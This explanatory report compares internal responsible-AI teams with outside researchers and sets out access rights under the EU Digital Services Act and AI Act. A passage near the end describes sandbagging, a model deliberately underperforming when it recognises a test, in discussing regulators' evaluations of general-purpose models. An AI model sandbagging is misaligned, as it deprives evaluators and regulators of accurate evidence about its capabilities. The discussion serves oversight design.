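# Legal access for outside researchers to high-risk AI, and whether it lets them match internal teams

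## What internal AI ethics teams do and what access they rely on

Many companies that build or use artificial intelligence employ people to check whether their systems discriminate, give dangerous answers or invite misuse. Here, "internal team" means any group of employees who do this work, which companies call responsible AI, AI ethics or AI safety. These employees can often open the training data, run unreleased versions of a model and question the engineers who built it. University researchers, journalists, auditors and public authorities study the same systems from outside, usually with much less access. Some laws now give some of these outsiders a right to more access, and some bills would do the same. How much such a right helps them depends on what internal teams do and how much of that work requires privileged access.

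Most technology companies began serious work on responsible AI only in 2018, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies. The review found that the work has since become more routine and professional, but that many practitioners still lack training, organisational support and tools that suit their products. Of the studies reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of what researchers know about internal teams is what practitioners chose to tell them.

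### High-risk systems and frontier models

A high-risk AI system is one used where errors can seriously harm health, safety or rights. A program that ranks job applicants is a standard example, since a flaw in it can deny people jobs without their learning why. A system's use, rather than its sophistication, puts it in this category, so a small model trained on a few thousand old applications can qualify as readily as a large one.

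The EU's AI Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and the second is AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. Companies do not yet have to meet the high-risk obligations for either group. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and postponed the date for products to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, when the European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

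A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. The newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are examples. US laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to define them by performance, because capability is more directly related to risk. Under their definition, a model counts as frontier while it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so it drops out as newer models overtake it. The main fear with a hiring tool is unfair treatment of individuals, but frontier models also raise fears of help with cyberattacks or weapons, theft of the model itself, and harmful behaviour that nobody intended.

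The categories can overlap. A recruitment firm may build its ranking tool on a frontier model rented from a developer, so that each company holds part of the evidence. The developer has the model and its training data, while the firm has the applications, the scores and the hiring records. A researcher with the right to inspect only one company may learn little about what the other holds.

### Who the outsiders are

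Independent researchers, such as academics and investigative journalists, choose their own questions and take no fee from the company they study. Most work with the same access as an ordinary customer. A vetted researcher is one whom a public authority has approved to receive non-public data for a stated project.

A third-party auditor is an outside organisation that checks a system or a company's practices against a stated standard, usually for a fee. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated tools used in employment decisions. The company under audit often pays the fee, which gives the auditor access but also a reason to keep the company happy.

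A regulator is the public authority that enforces the law, and it can back a request for evidence with penalties. If it lacks specialists, it can appoint an expert to examine a system. The expert investigates the regulator's question, relies on the regulator's powers to get access, and reports to the regulator. An embedded evaluator works inside a company for a time, with access close to an employee's.

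Companies also bring in outsiders of their own choosing. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company worked over the past year with ten firms that specialise in general AI risk and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its failures). Another eight firms and government institutes supplied specialist knowledge of dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

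### Four kinds of access

The terms for describing access come from security and software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. For example, the auditor might submit the same CV twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and compare the results.

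Grey-box access also gives researchers some internal information, such as output probabilities or part of the model's internal activity. Suppose the tool accepts both CVs, but with a probability of 95 per cent for the man and 55 per cent for the woman. A researcher who saw only the two decisions would miss that gap.

White-box access is full access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), architecture and internal activity. It lets the auditor calculate which words in a CV lower its score. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further), which can reveal abilities or biases that ordinary questions miss.

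Outside-the-box access covers the training data, source code, logs, documents and staff surrounding the model. The auditor can read the past hiring decisions the model learned from, and ask an engineer why the team treated a career break as a warning sign.

In Casper and colleagues' scheme, three of the four kinds of access form a scale, and outside-the-box access is separate from it. A thorough audit needs some access to both the model and the documents, because an evaluator who has the source code and training records but cannot query the model cannot run even a simple test, and one who has only the weights cannot review how the developer gathered the data. They also describe an arrangement just short of white-box access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy it.

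Other writers define these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has logs and prompts but cannot see inside the model. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access. A statute or contract that promised "white-box access" without listing what it includes could lead to a dispute over whether it covers training data.

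In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) typically associate internal teams with white-box access, third-party auditors with grey-box, regulators with either, and outside researchers and ordinary users with black-box. This is a sketch of common arrangements, not a survey. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, the lowest of these levels, as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited.

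### Six tasks of an internal team

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020), written by a group made up almost entirely of Google employees, proposes a five-stage procedure for thorough internal audits, drawing on practices in aerospace, medical devices and finance. During scoping, the auditors read the product plan and ask who could be hurt by the system. During mapping, they work out who built which part, interview the engineers and start a list of ways the system could fail. Next they collect the documents, and then they test the system, starting with the most serious risks on the list. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's declared principles and agree with the engineers on a plan for repairs.

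They tried the procedure on two invented clients. One wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and the audit ended with advice to retrain the model on more varied faces and ask users for permission. The other wanted a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a mistake could break up a family or leave a child in danger. In that case, the audit might stall or end the project. The exercise shows what a team could do with a fully cooperative client, but it doesn't show that any team has done it.

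Microsoft's account of its practice up to mid-2026 describes a much larger operation, with a central office, a red team, and responsible-AI specialists in each product group. The account is the company's own, so it is good evidence of what the company does but weaker evidence of how well it works. Together, the two documents suggest six tasks. The table lists what each one needs, drawing also on the catalogue of access types in Brundage and colleagues.

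| Task | Data | Model access | Documents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing training data | Training and fine-tuning data | Little or none | Records of sources, collection and filtering | Data engineers, data labellers |
| Testing before release | Test sets, results by group of people | Unreleased versions, with and without safeguards; weights for the deepest tests | Intended uses, list of possible failures, earlier results | Engineers, subject experts |
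| Monitoring use | Live inputs and outputs, complaints, real-world outcomes | The version in use | Usage policies, logging rules | Operations and support staff |
| Investigating incidents | Logs, prompts and records of actions from the time of the event | The exact version that ran, with the means to replay it | History of changes and settings | Security staff, engineers, those affected |
| Advising on design | Research on users, past incidents | Prototypes | Product plan, impact assessment | Product managers, designers, affected groups |
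| Delaying or stopping a launch | Findings from the other tasks | The version due for release | Release criteria, repair plan, sign-offs | Executives who can refuse |

Reviewing training data can expose a problem before anyone runs the model. In the photo-booth example, Raji and colleagues consulted a datasheet, a standard record of what a dataset contains and how its makers gathered it. The faces were fairly balanced by sex, at 58.1 per cent female, but 77.8 per cent belonged to people aged 45 or under. Internal teams can also act on what they find. Microsoft filtered explicit violence and child sexual exploitation imagery out of the training data for two image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. An outsider with only the finished model can't see such choices directly and can only look for their effects.

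Employees who test a model before release can compare its behavior with and without safety filters. Customers can't make this comparison, so when they get a refusal, they cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced it. The MAI-Image-1 team first tested the raw model with all external safety filters off and found that hostile prompts could produce some harmful images. They then switched the filters on, ran a set of in-house attack prompts, added more detectors, and repeated the process on a public benchmark. After a final child safety check, they made the filters stricter, which also blocked some harmless images. Because they had tested the model with and without filters, they knew which failures only the filters prevented.

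Once a product is in use, the evidence of how it behaves is in its logs. Microsoft searches the logs of its office assistant, M365 Copilot, for attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation, both as they happen and afterwards. Monitoring a hiring tool would mean tracking scores and job offers for different groups over months, and the employer holds those records. An outside tester can repeat the same queries every week but cannot see how the system responded to anyone else.

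Internal teams and outside researchers can depend on each other when investigating incidents. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to reach files without leaving the usual trace in the customer's audit log. A separate Microsoft system had captured the activity, and the company analysed more than 90 million security logs to find out whether anyone had exploited the gap. It reported no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault. That finding is based on records only Microsoft holds, so outside researchers could not have searched for victims themselves.

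People inside a company may not have full access either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial advice firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm's staff can review logs and prompts and check whether someone planted false text in the documents the assistant consults, but only the model's developer can test whether poisoned training examples caused the behaviour. A regulator who sees only the outputs has to infer the cause by probing the assistant, and can be less confident in the result. Some evidence, such as the exact text in front of the model when it acted, soon disappears unless somebody saves it, so it may be gone by the time an investigator arrives weeks later.

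Advice on design has to come while the design can still change. Reviewers of Copilot Health, a Microsoft service that answers medical questions, worried that people would leave out important details. For example, someone who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long-haul flight. The team therefore had the product ask follow-up questions. This kind of influence depends on colleagues being willing to listen, and they may not be. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports that resistance among project staff was a more pressing problem than any shortcoming in the tools. The study drew on roughly 22 hours of observing meetings and five formal interviews at a single technology organisation that wanted to spread responsible-AI processes. The result may not apply widely, though it is consistent with the uneven support that Deng and colleagues found across the field.

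Delaying or stopping a launch is the task with the most at stake and the least public evidence. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. It also examined more than 450 "Sensitive Uses", those that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. These figures don't show how many releases or uses were refused. In a filing published through the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company commits to pausing development and deployment if it meets a frontier risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Executives make the decision and can overrule the team. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit and can slide into managing its reputation.

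### Five questions for comparing insiders and outsiders

The level of model access explains only part of the difference between an employee and an outside researcher. A fuller comparison covers what each can see, run and change, what each may publish, and how much time and computing power each has.

Internal teams may have access to data, logs, documents and the colleagues who can explain them. If a product team never recorded a decision, internal auditors can sometimes make it write the record afterwards. An outsider with a right only to existing documents would receive nothing in that case.

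Internal teams can run versions of a model ranging from the public product to ones with most safeguards removed, so two people with "access to the model" may be testing quite different things. Brundage and colleagues list versions with most safeguards removed among what a company may give auditors, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered a dangerous question.

Time and computing power limit all of this work. Rare failures may take many attempts to find, and each attempt costs money. Employees can also start before the design is settled and return after every change. Brundage and colleagues warn that some of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. An outside researcher who has the right files for only a week therefore lacks employee-level access, meaning the access that a company's own staff have for the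 same task.

Outside researchers can have an advantage in publishing, because academics can share their findings with everyone while internal auditors report mainly to colleagues. This advantage shrinks when researchers get access through a contract with the developer, who can then have a substantial say in the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Internal teams, auditors, regulators and outside researchers also differ in their power to change a system. An internal team can ask for new training data, a stricter filter or a later launch, and can argue for it with the people who decide. An auditor can withhold a favourable opinion, and a regulator may be able to order a correction. An outside researcher can publish and hope that the company responds, possibly long after the system has started to sort applicants.

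## How vetted researchers get platform data under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, is the main statute that lets independent researchers apply for a company's non-public data. Before the Act, researchers depended on a platform's goodwill or on personal contacts for such data, as Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. Article 40 made providing access a legal duty for the largest services.

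The duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as "very large", with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a running summary of the law, lists services run by Meta, Google, X, LinkedIn, TikTok and Zalando among them. Article 40 does not cover an employer's CV-ranking program or a bank's credit model, however much harm either could do.

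Researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures companies take against them. The risks named in the Act include the spread of illegal content, damage to elections, harm to minors and to public health, and negative effects on fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. "Systemic risks" can be read broadly or narrowly, and *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) points out that a researcher's access depends on how one national regulator interprets the term.

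### Public and non-public data

Article 40 contains two routes to platform data. Paragraph 12 covers data already visible on a service's public pages, and paragraph 4 covers data the company holds internally. The table draws on the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), the Commission's guide for applicants.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publicly accessible data, such as public posts | Non-public data, such as records of what each user saw |
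| Who can apply | Researchers free of commercial interests, including those at non-profit bodies | Researchers who also belong to a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
| Speed | Without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible | A decision within 80 working days, which the regulator can extend |
| Duty to publish | Not a condition of access | Results must be free to the public |

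The route to public data has been open since February 2024. Its weakness is that the platform judges the application. Seiling and colleagues report that application forms ranged from 8 questions at Snap to 55 at Meta. Platforms refused some researchers because they lived outside the EU, although the Act sets no such condition. Others had to narrow their projects repeatedly. Even successful applicants found faults in the data when they compared it with data they had collected from the site themselves.

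### Applying for non-public data

A researcher who wants internal data must first work out what to ask for. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, requires each platform to publish a catalogue that describes the data it holds and suggests conditions for access. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may request data that it omits. But outsiders seldom know what else exists, and van de Kerkhof compares them to diners ordering without knowing what is in the kitchen. The catalogues were still highly superficial in September 2026, according to Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) summarises her conference talk.

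The researcher then applies through an online portal. Ireland's media regulator lists seven conditions in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Each researcher must:

1. belong to a research organisation;
2. be independent of commercial interests;
3. disclose who is funding the work;
4. show that they can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal information;
5. show that the project needs the data, and needs it for the period requested;
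6. study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them;
7. promise to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

Applicants have to document most of this. An employment contract can prove affiliation, and the funding statement should give the source, amount and duration of each contribution. A request for personal data also needs a legal basis under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and evidence that the researchers have assessed the risks to the people concerned.

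Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that supervises the Act there. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base, but only the latter can approve the request. The researcher's home coordinator gives an opinion and forwards the application. If it is forwarded to Ireland, the *Broadcasting Act 2009* treats it as an application made there. Most very large services have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most cases. Article 40 does not require researchers to live in the EU, so a university in Brazil could apply on the same terms as one in Berlin.

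The coordinator has 80 working days (about four months) to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal demand, called a "reasoned request", that sets out the data, the conditions of access, and the start and end dates. The coordinator also publishes a summary, so later applicants can see what earlier ones obtained.

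### What the platform can object to

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. It can argue that it has no access to the data, or that sharing it would create significant vulnerabilities, for example by exposing trade secrets or weakening the service's security.

If the platform says it doesn't have access to the data, the coordinator asks for proof and checks whether the problem is permanent. The data may never have existed, or encryption may keep the platform from reading it. If the platform says granting access would create a vulnerability, the coordinator weighs how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. Under the European Commission's rules, commercial considerations can justify a more secure form of access but do not automatically justify a refusal. Van de Kerkhof doubts that a coordinator or researcher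 can do much to verify an objection, since neither has a full list of what the platform holds.

The coordinator rules on the objection within another 15 days. A platform that still disagrees has five working days to propose mediation, which it must pay for and the coordinator may decline. The two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and at most 40 more to reach agreement. If they fail, the coordinator's decision stands, although the platform can go to court at any point. Van de Kerkhof puts the whole process at up to 150 working days, around seven months, excluding the time to propose and arrange mediation. A researcher on a short grant might receive the data after the funding ends.

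### How researchers see the data and publish results

The coordinator decides how researchers get access, based on how sensitive the data is. It may let the platform send the data to the researchers' own storage. For more sensitive data, it can require a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where researchers can analyse the data but not take it away. The platform or another company runs this system, and the operator must give each researcher a personal login and record who did what. The operator must also supply enough computing power for the project, which removes one of the disadvantages outsiders usually have.

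Platforms must also provide the documents needed to understand the data, including codebooks, records of changes and descriptions of the system's architecture. They cannot restrict the researchers' choice of software unless the coordinator's conditions allow it. Researchers have no right to question the engineers who designed the system. They can suggest conditions of access in their application, but van de Kerkhof notes that they have no formal role when the coordinator sets those conditions.

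Vetted researchers must publish their results, but they do not have to publish the underlying data. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) warn that a data access contract may stop researchers from showing the data to anyone outside their team. Peer reviewers could then read the findings but not check them.

### Applications and refusals since October 2025

The delegated act took effect on 29 October 2025. Coimisiún na Meán had surveyed 116 researchers that spring about their needs, their readiness and the barriers they faced. The law firm Matheson cites survey evidence of strong interest in the route to non-public data. Applications have been modest by comparison.

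Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied as soon as the portal opened, a day before the rules took effect. The team, two computer scientists and a lawyer at two Dutch universities, wanted to study whether paid influencers and political live streams on TikTok had unfairly boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not deliver reliably, and for non-public material, including content that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

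Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved their affiliation because their documents were in a language the regulator does not accept. They had also said too little about their independence, their security measures, their need for the data and what they would publish. Two of them had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

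The researchers accept much of the blame for the refusal, and they applied before the regulators had published detailed guidance. They concluded that applying is more like a legal proceeding than a grant application, and that applicants should involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A large university can probably arrange that, but a small research group may not be able to. Their account covers only one refusal, and it is better evidence about the paperwork than about how the regulator would treat a well-documented request for sensitive data.

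On 19 May 2026 the Commission and several coordinators met the platforms to prepare for the first data requests. The platforms reported on their preparations and promised to cooperate. Coordinators had received 49 applications by then and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media companies, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features.

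Four months later, no coordinator had approved an application for non-public data, according to Bruns's account of Weller's talk on 16 September 2026. Researchers therefore had no internal data from this route nearly eleven months after the rules took effect. About 80 working days had passed since the roundtable, so even the newest of the 49 applications had reached the normal time limit. Weller said coordinators went through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval. This could explain the delay and might produce stronger applications.

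### Enforcement over access for researchers

The Commission enforces Article 40 against very large services, and its cases so far have concerned public data. It has opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, partly over suspected failures to give researchers access. AliExpress offered commitments, which the Commission made binding in June 2025. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were in breach.

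The case against X has gone furthest. The Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025, the first penalty under the Act. The grounds included X's restrictions on researchers' access to public data and its blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, so the fine was not for restricting access alone. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that on 15 July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct its violations.

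X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to join the case on X's side, and that the Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine. A ruling could affect how firmly the Commission enforces the public route. The non-public route has not reached enforcement, because a platform cannot defy a reasoned request until a coordinator has sent one.

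### How far the right reaches AI

Recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each user sees, are the clearest case. The delegated act gives examples of data that researchers can request, including the data used to personalise recommendations and records of what individual users saw and did. Other examples are data about automated content moderation and the results of tests on new features before launch. Many of those tests are A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a feature to different groups of users and compares how the groups behave.

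Suppose a researcher suspects that LinkedIn shows better-paid jobs to men. Under Article 40, the researcher could request data on which adverts men and women saw, and the results of experiments LinkedIn ran before it changed the ranking. Article 40 would not cover the employers who then chose among the applicants.

Neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", so it is unclear how much further the right extends. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap by reading "data" as predefined, anonymised sets of figures. Van de Kerkhof is unsure whether "data" includes internal policy documents or a platform's inferences about its users, such as their likely political views. Seiling and colleagues, however, say researchers can request internal documents on governance decisions.

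The European Commission's examples do not include a model's weights or a right to run the model. The list is open-ended, so a researcher could ask for either, but the platform would almost certainly object that its trade secrets were at risk. In AI auditing terms, Article 40(4) mainly provides outside-the-box access. The Act lets regulators order a platform to explain how its algorithms work, but it does not give researchers that power.

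Researchers can request data on generative AI when it is part of a designated service. In the first week of the new rules, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch requested data on Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above ordinary search results. It wanted to know how many people still visit other websites after a search and how many read the overview and stay on Google. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that AlgorithmWatch is already using its access for this investigation. But AlgorithmWatch's announcement describes only a request, and Weller's account implies that nobody had approved the request by mid-September.

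ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vetted researchers should then be able to apply for OpenAI's internal data. The route for public data will probably be less useful, since most ChatGPT activity takes place in private conversations.

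It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, which would make it a valid subject for research too. Even if that argument fails, they think the search function alone raises questions about the underlying model, including its training data and how it ranks sources. If regulators decide that the designation covers only search, researchers could study which news sites ChatGPT cites but might have no right to data on how it responds to a suicidal teenager without searching the web.

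Article 40 does not cover a frontier model that a company sells only to other businesses, unless the model runs inside a designated service. The EU's AI Act has no similar process for researchers to apply for access.

### Which internal tasks this access supports

Article 40(4) is best suited to monitoring a system in use. Records of what people saw, what they clicked and which posts moderators removed are much the same evidence an internal team would examine. A researcher with several years of these records could look for slow changes that no single test would reveal. But the access is for one project and ends on a fixed date, while an internal team can keep monitoring.

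It could also help researchers investigate incidents. Records of changes might show that a platform altered its ranking system shortly before a harmful video spread. But a researcher who applies after the event may wait more than half a year for access, and by then the records may be gone.

Researchers can obtain the results of a company's pre-release experiments, usually after the feature has launched. They can then check whether the company ignored a warning in its own figures, but they cannot run a test that the company never thought of or try an unreleased version with its safety filters switched off.

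Researchers may be able to review training data for recommendation systems, because the Commission's list includes the data used to personalise them. For a chatbot, a coordinator would have to accept that the training data was necessary to study a systemic risk, and no coordinator has yet had to decide that about ChatGPT.

Researchers can publish their findings, and the Commission can use them in its own cases, but researchers have no role in advising on design or delaying a launch. Publication and Commission cases change products slowly. In X's case, two years passed between the Commission's preliminary findings and its approval of the company's plan to fix the problems.

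## Who may inspect AI systems and models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, covers hiring tools, credit models and frontier models that fall outside the Digital Services Act. It also grants broader inspection powers, which in some cases extend to source code and model weights. But only public authorities, approved testing bodies and experts appointed by the European Commission hold these powers. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national regulators supervise most high-risk systems.

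| Who | What they may inspect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | Documents and datasets of high-risk systems; source code | Source code only as a last resort |
| Fundamental-rights body, such as an equality body | Information and documents that companies keep under the Act | Must ask through the market surveillance authority |
| Notified body | Documents and datasets; the trained model | Model only as a last resort; no role for most hiring, credit and welfare systems |
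| AI Office, for AI systems | Systems, records, premises and staff explanations | Only certain systems, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model |
| AI Office, for general-purpose models | Anything from ordinary queries to weights and hosting infrastructure | Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation |
| Expert appointed by the Commission | What the Commission's access decision covers | Independence and confidentiality |
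| Independent researcher | Public registers and published summaries | No procedure for requesting more |

### Documents first, source code last

Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that check whether products on sale comply with EU law. For a bank's credit model, the authority will usually be the financial supervisor. Article 74 of the Act requires the provider (the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name) to give the authority full access to the documentation and the training and testing data. The authority may ask for remote access, but only to what its task requires.

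An authority can demand source code only if the code is necessary to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and checks based on the company's data and documents have failed to settle the question. Suppose an authority suspects that a CV-ranking program marks down applicants who took a career break. It would have to read the documentation, examine the old applications the program was trained on and probably run some tests before it could request the code, which an employee might open on the first day.

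Inspecting the code may not reveal a penalty for career breaks, because in a machine-learning system the penalty is likely to be in the weights, which Article 74 does not mention. General EU product law lets authorities demand access to embedded software where they need it, and an authority could argue that this includes the weights.

Equality bodies, data protection authorities and similar organisations have a separate power to obtain documents under Article 77, which the Digital Omnibus rewrote. They could previously ask a company directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. They must now ask that authority, which has to supply the documents without undue delay and get them from the company if necessary. *Article 77* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new versions together.

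An equality body investigating a hiring tool therefore depends on how quickly another regulator responds. But the power now covers "any information or documentation", whereas the old text covered only documentation. The bodies also keep any right they have under other laws to question companies directly, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus. If the documents don't show whether a company broke the law, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. The authority must involve the body closely, but Article 77 does not let the body run the tests alone.

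### Outside assessment before sale

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess products before sale. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, it examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, has full access to the training and testing data. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. When all other reasonable means have failed, it can send a reasoned request for the trained model, including its parameters.

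This comes closer to an internal team's pre-release testing than anything a vetted researcher can obtain under the Digital Services Act. But it does not apply to most of the systems that decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, because their providers assess themselves. Among the stand-alone systems that the AI Act lists as high-risk, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, as the Omnibus preamble confirms. Even then, the provider can choose self-assessment if it has followed the relevant EU technical standards.

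AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the product's assessment procedure. If that procedure involves a notified body, the Omnibus applies Annex VII's rules on access to data and models. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following approved standards, and the Omnibus keeps that option.

### Later dates and older systems

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for products, citing the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as one reason. It did not postpone Article 74, so authorities already have a right to inspect the required documents, although companies do not have to write them until those dates.

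The Act's high-risk rules apply to a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers the type and model, so it also applies to new copies of an old system. A CV-ranking program first sold in November 2027 could remain outside the rules for years if its design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so that deadline applies to an old welfare-fraud tool but not to an old hiring tool used by private employers. Commercial software changes often, so the exemption's reach will depend largely on which changes regulators count as significant.

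Most of the Act no longer applies to AI in machinery, such as a safety system on a factory robot. The Commission must write matching safety requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The provisions it must carry over include those on risk management, data and record-keeping, but not Article 74.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office is now also responsible for AI that forms part of a very large platform or search engine. For example, if a frontier developer sold a CV-ranking tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model. If a recruitment firm paid to use the model and built the tool itself, a national authority would supervise the tool, and the AI Office would supervise only the model.

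The evidence would then be split between regulators as well as companies. The Act partly deals with this by requiring the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for companies that break this rule.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to provide access and explanations. Its officials can enter premises in the EU, copy records, and ask staff to explain them. They can also order a company to preserve data. A company that refuses to cooperate risks daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

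These powers extend beyond high-risk systems. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned any AI system that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the system is meant for that purpose or lacks adequate safeguards. The AI Office could, for example, inspect a chatbot under its supervision to see whether the chatbot's safeguards work.

### Employee-level access to general-purpose models

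Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents are not enough to establish whether the company complies with the Act. The Office can also investigate a model that may pose systemic risks, meaning risks of serious, large-scale harm from the most capable models. Before demanding access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

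The Act gives little detail about the form of access. It mentions application programming interfaces (APIs, which let a program send queries to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission added details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

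Under these rules, the Commission first adopts a decision that names the technical means, tools and components it wants, the conditions of access and the deadline. The decision may also set minimum speeds and volumes for queries. These minimums prevent a company from formally granting access but answering so slowly that evaluators cannot run enough tests to find a rare failure.

The decision can cover source code, weights and the infrastructure that runs the model. It can also let evaluators inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access may include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to ...". The Commission's requests must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a simple check of a copyright policy would not justify copying a model's weights.

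One reason for such deep access is that a model may deliberately perform worse when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent evaluator. METR warned that its set-up was not robust to sandbagging and that it had limited information for interpreting the results. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, argues that evaluators could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Uuk also expects the list of access types to reduce the risk of long court battles over what Article 92 allows.

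Uuk wanted the regulation to state that evaluators could test a model with and without its safeguards. The final text does not mention these versions, but the Commission could probably still obtain whichever of them the company's employees use, and the company must not impose constraints that materially impede a proper evaluation. The text also sets no minimum time for testing, although Uuk had asked for testing periods that reflect a model's complexity and risk.

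The Commission can require a company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise, the company could read the test questions from the logs and adjust the model before the next round. Internal testers do not need this protection from their own employer.

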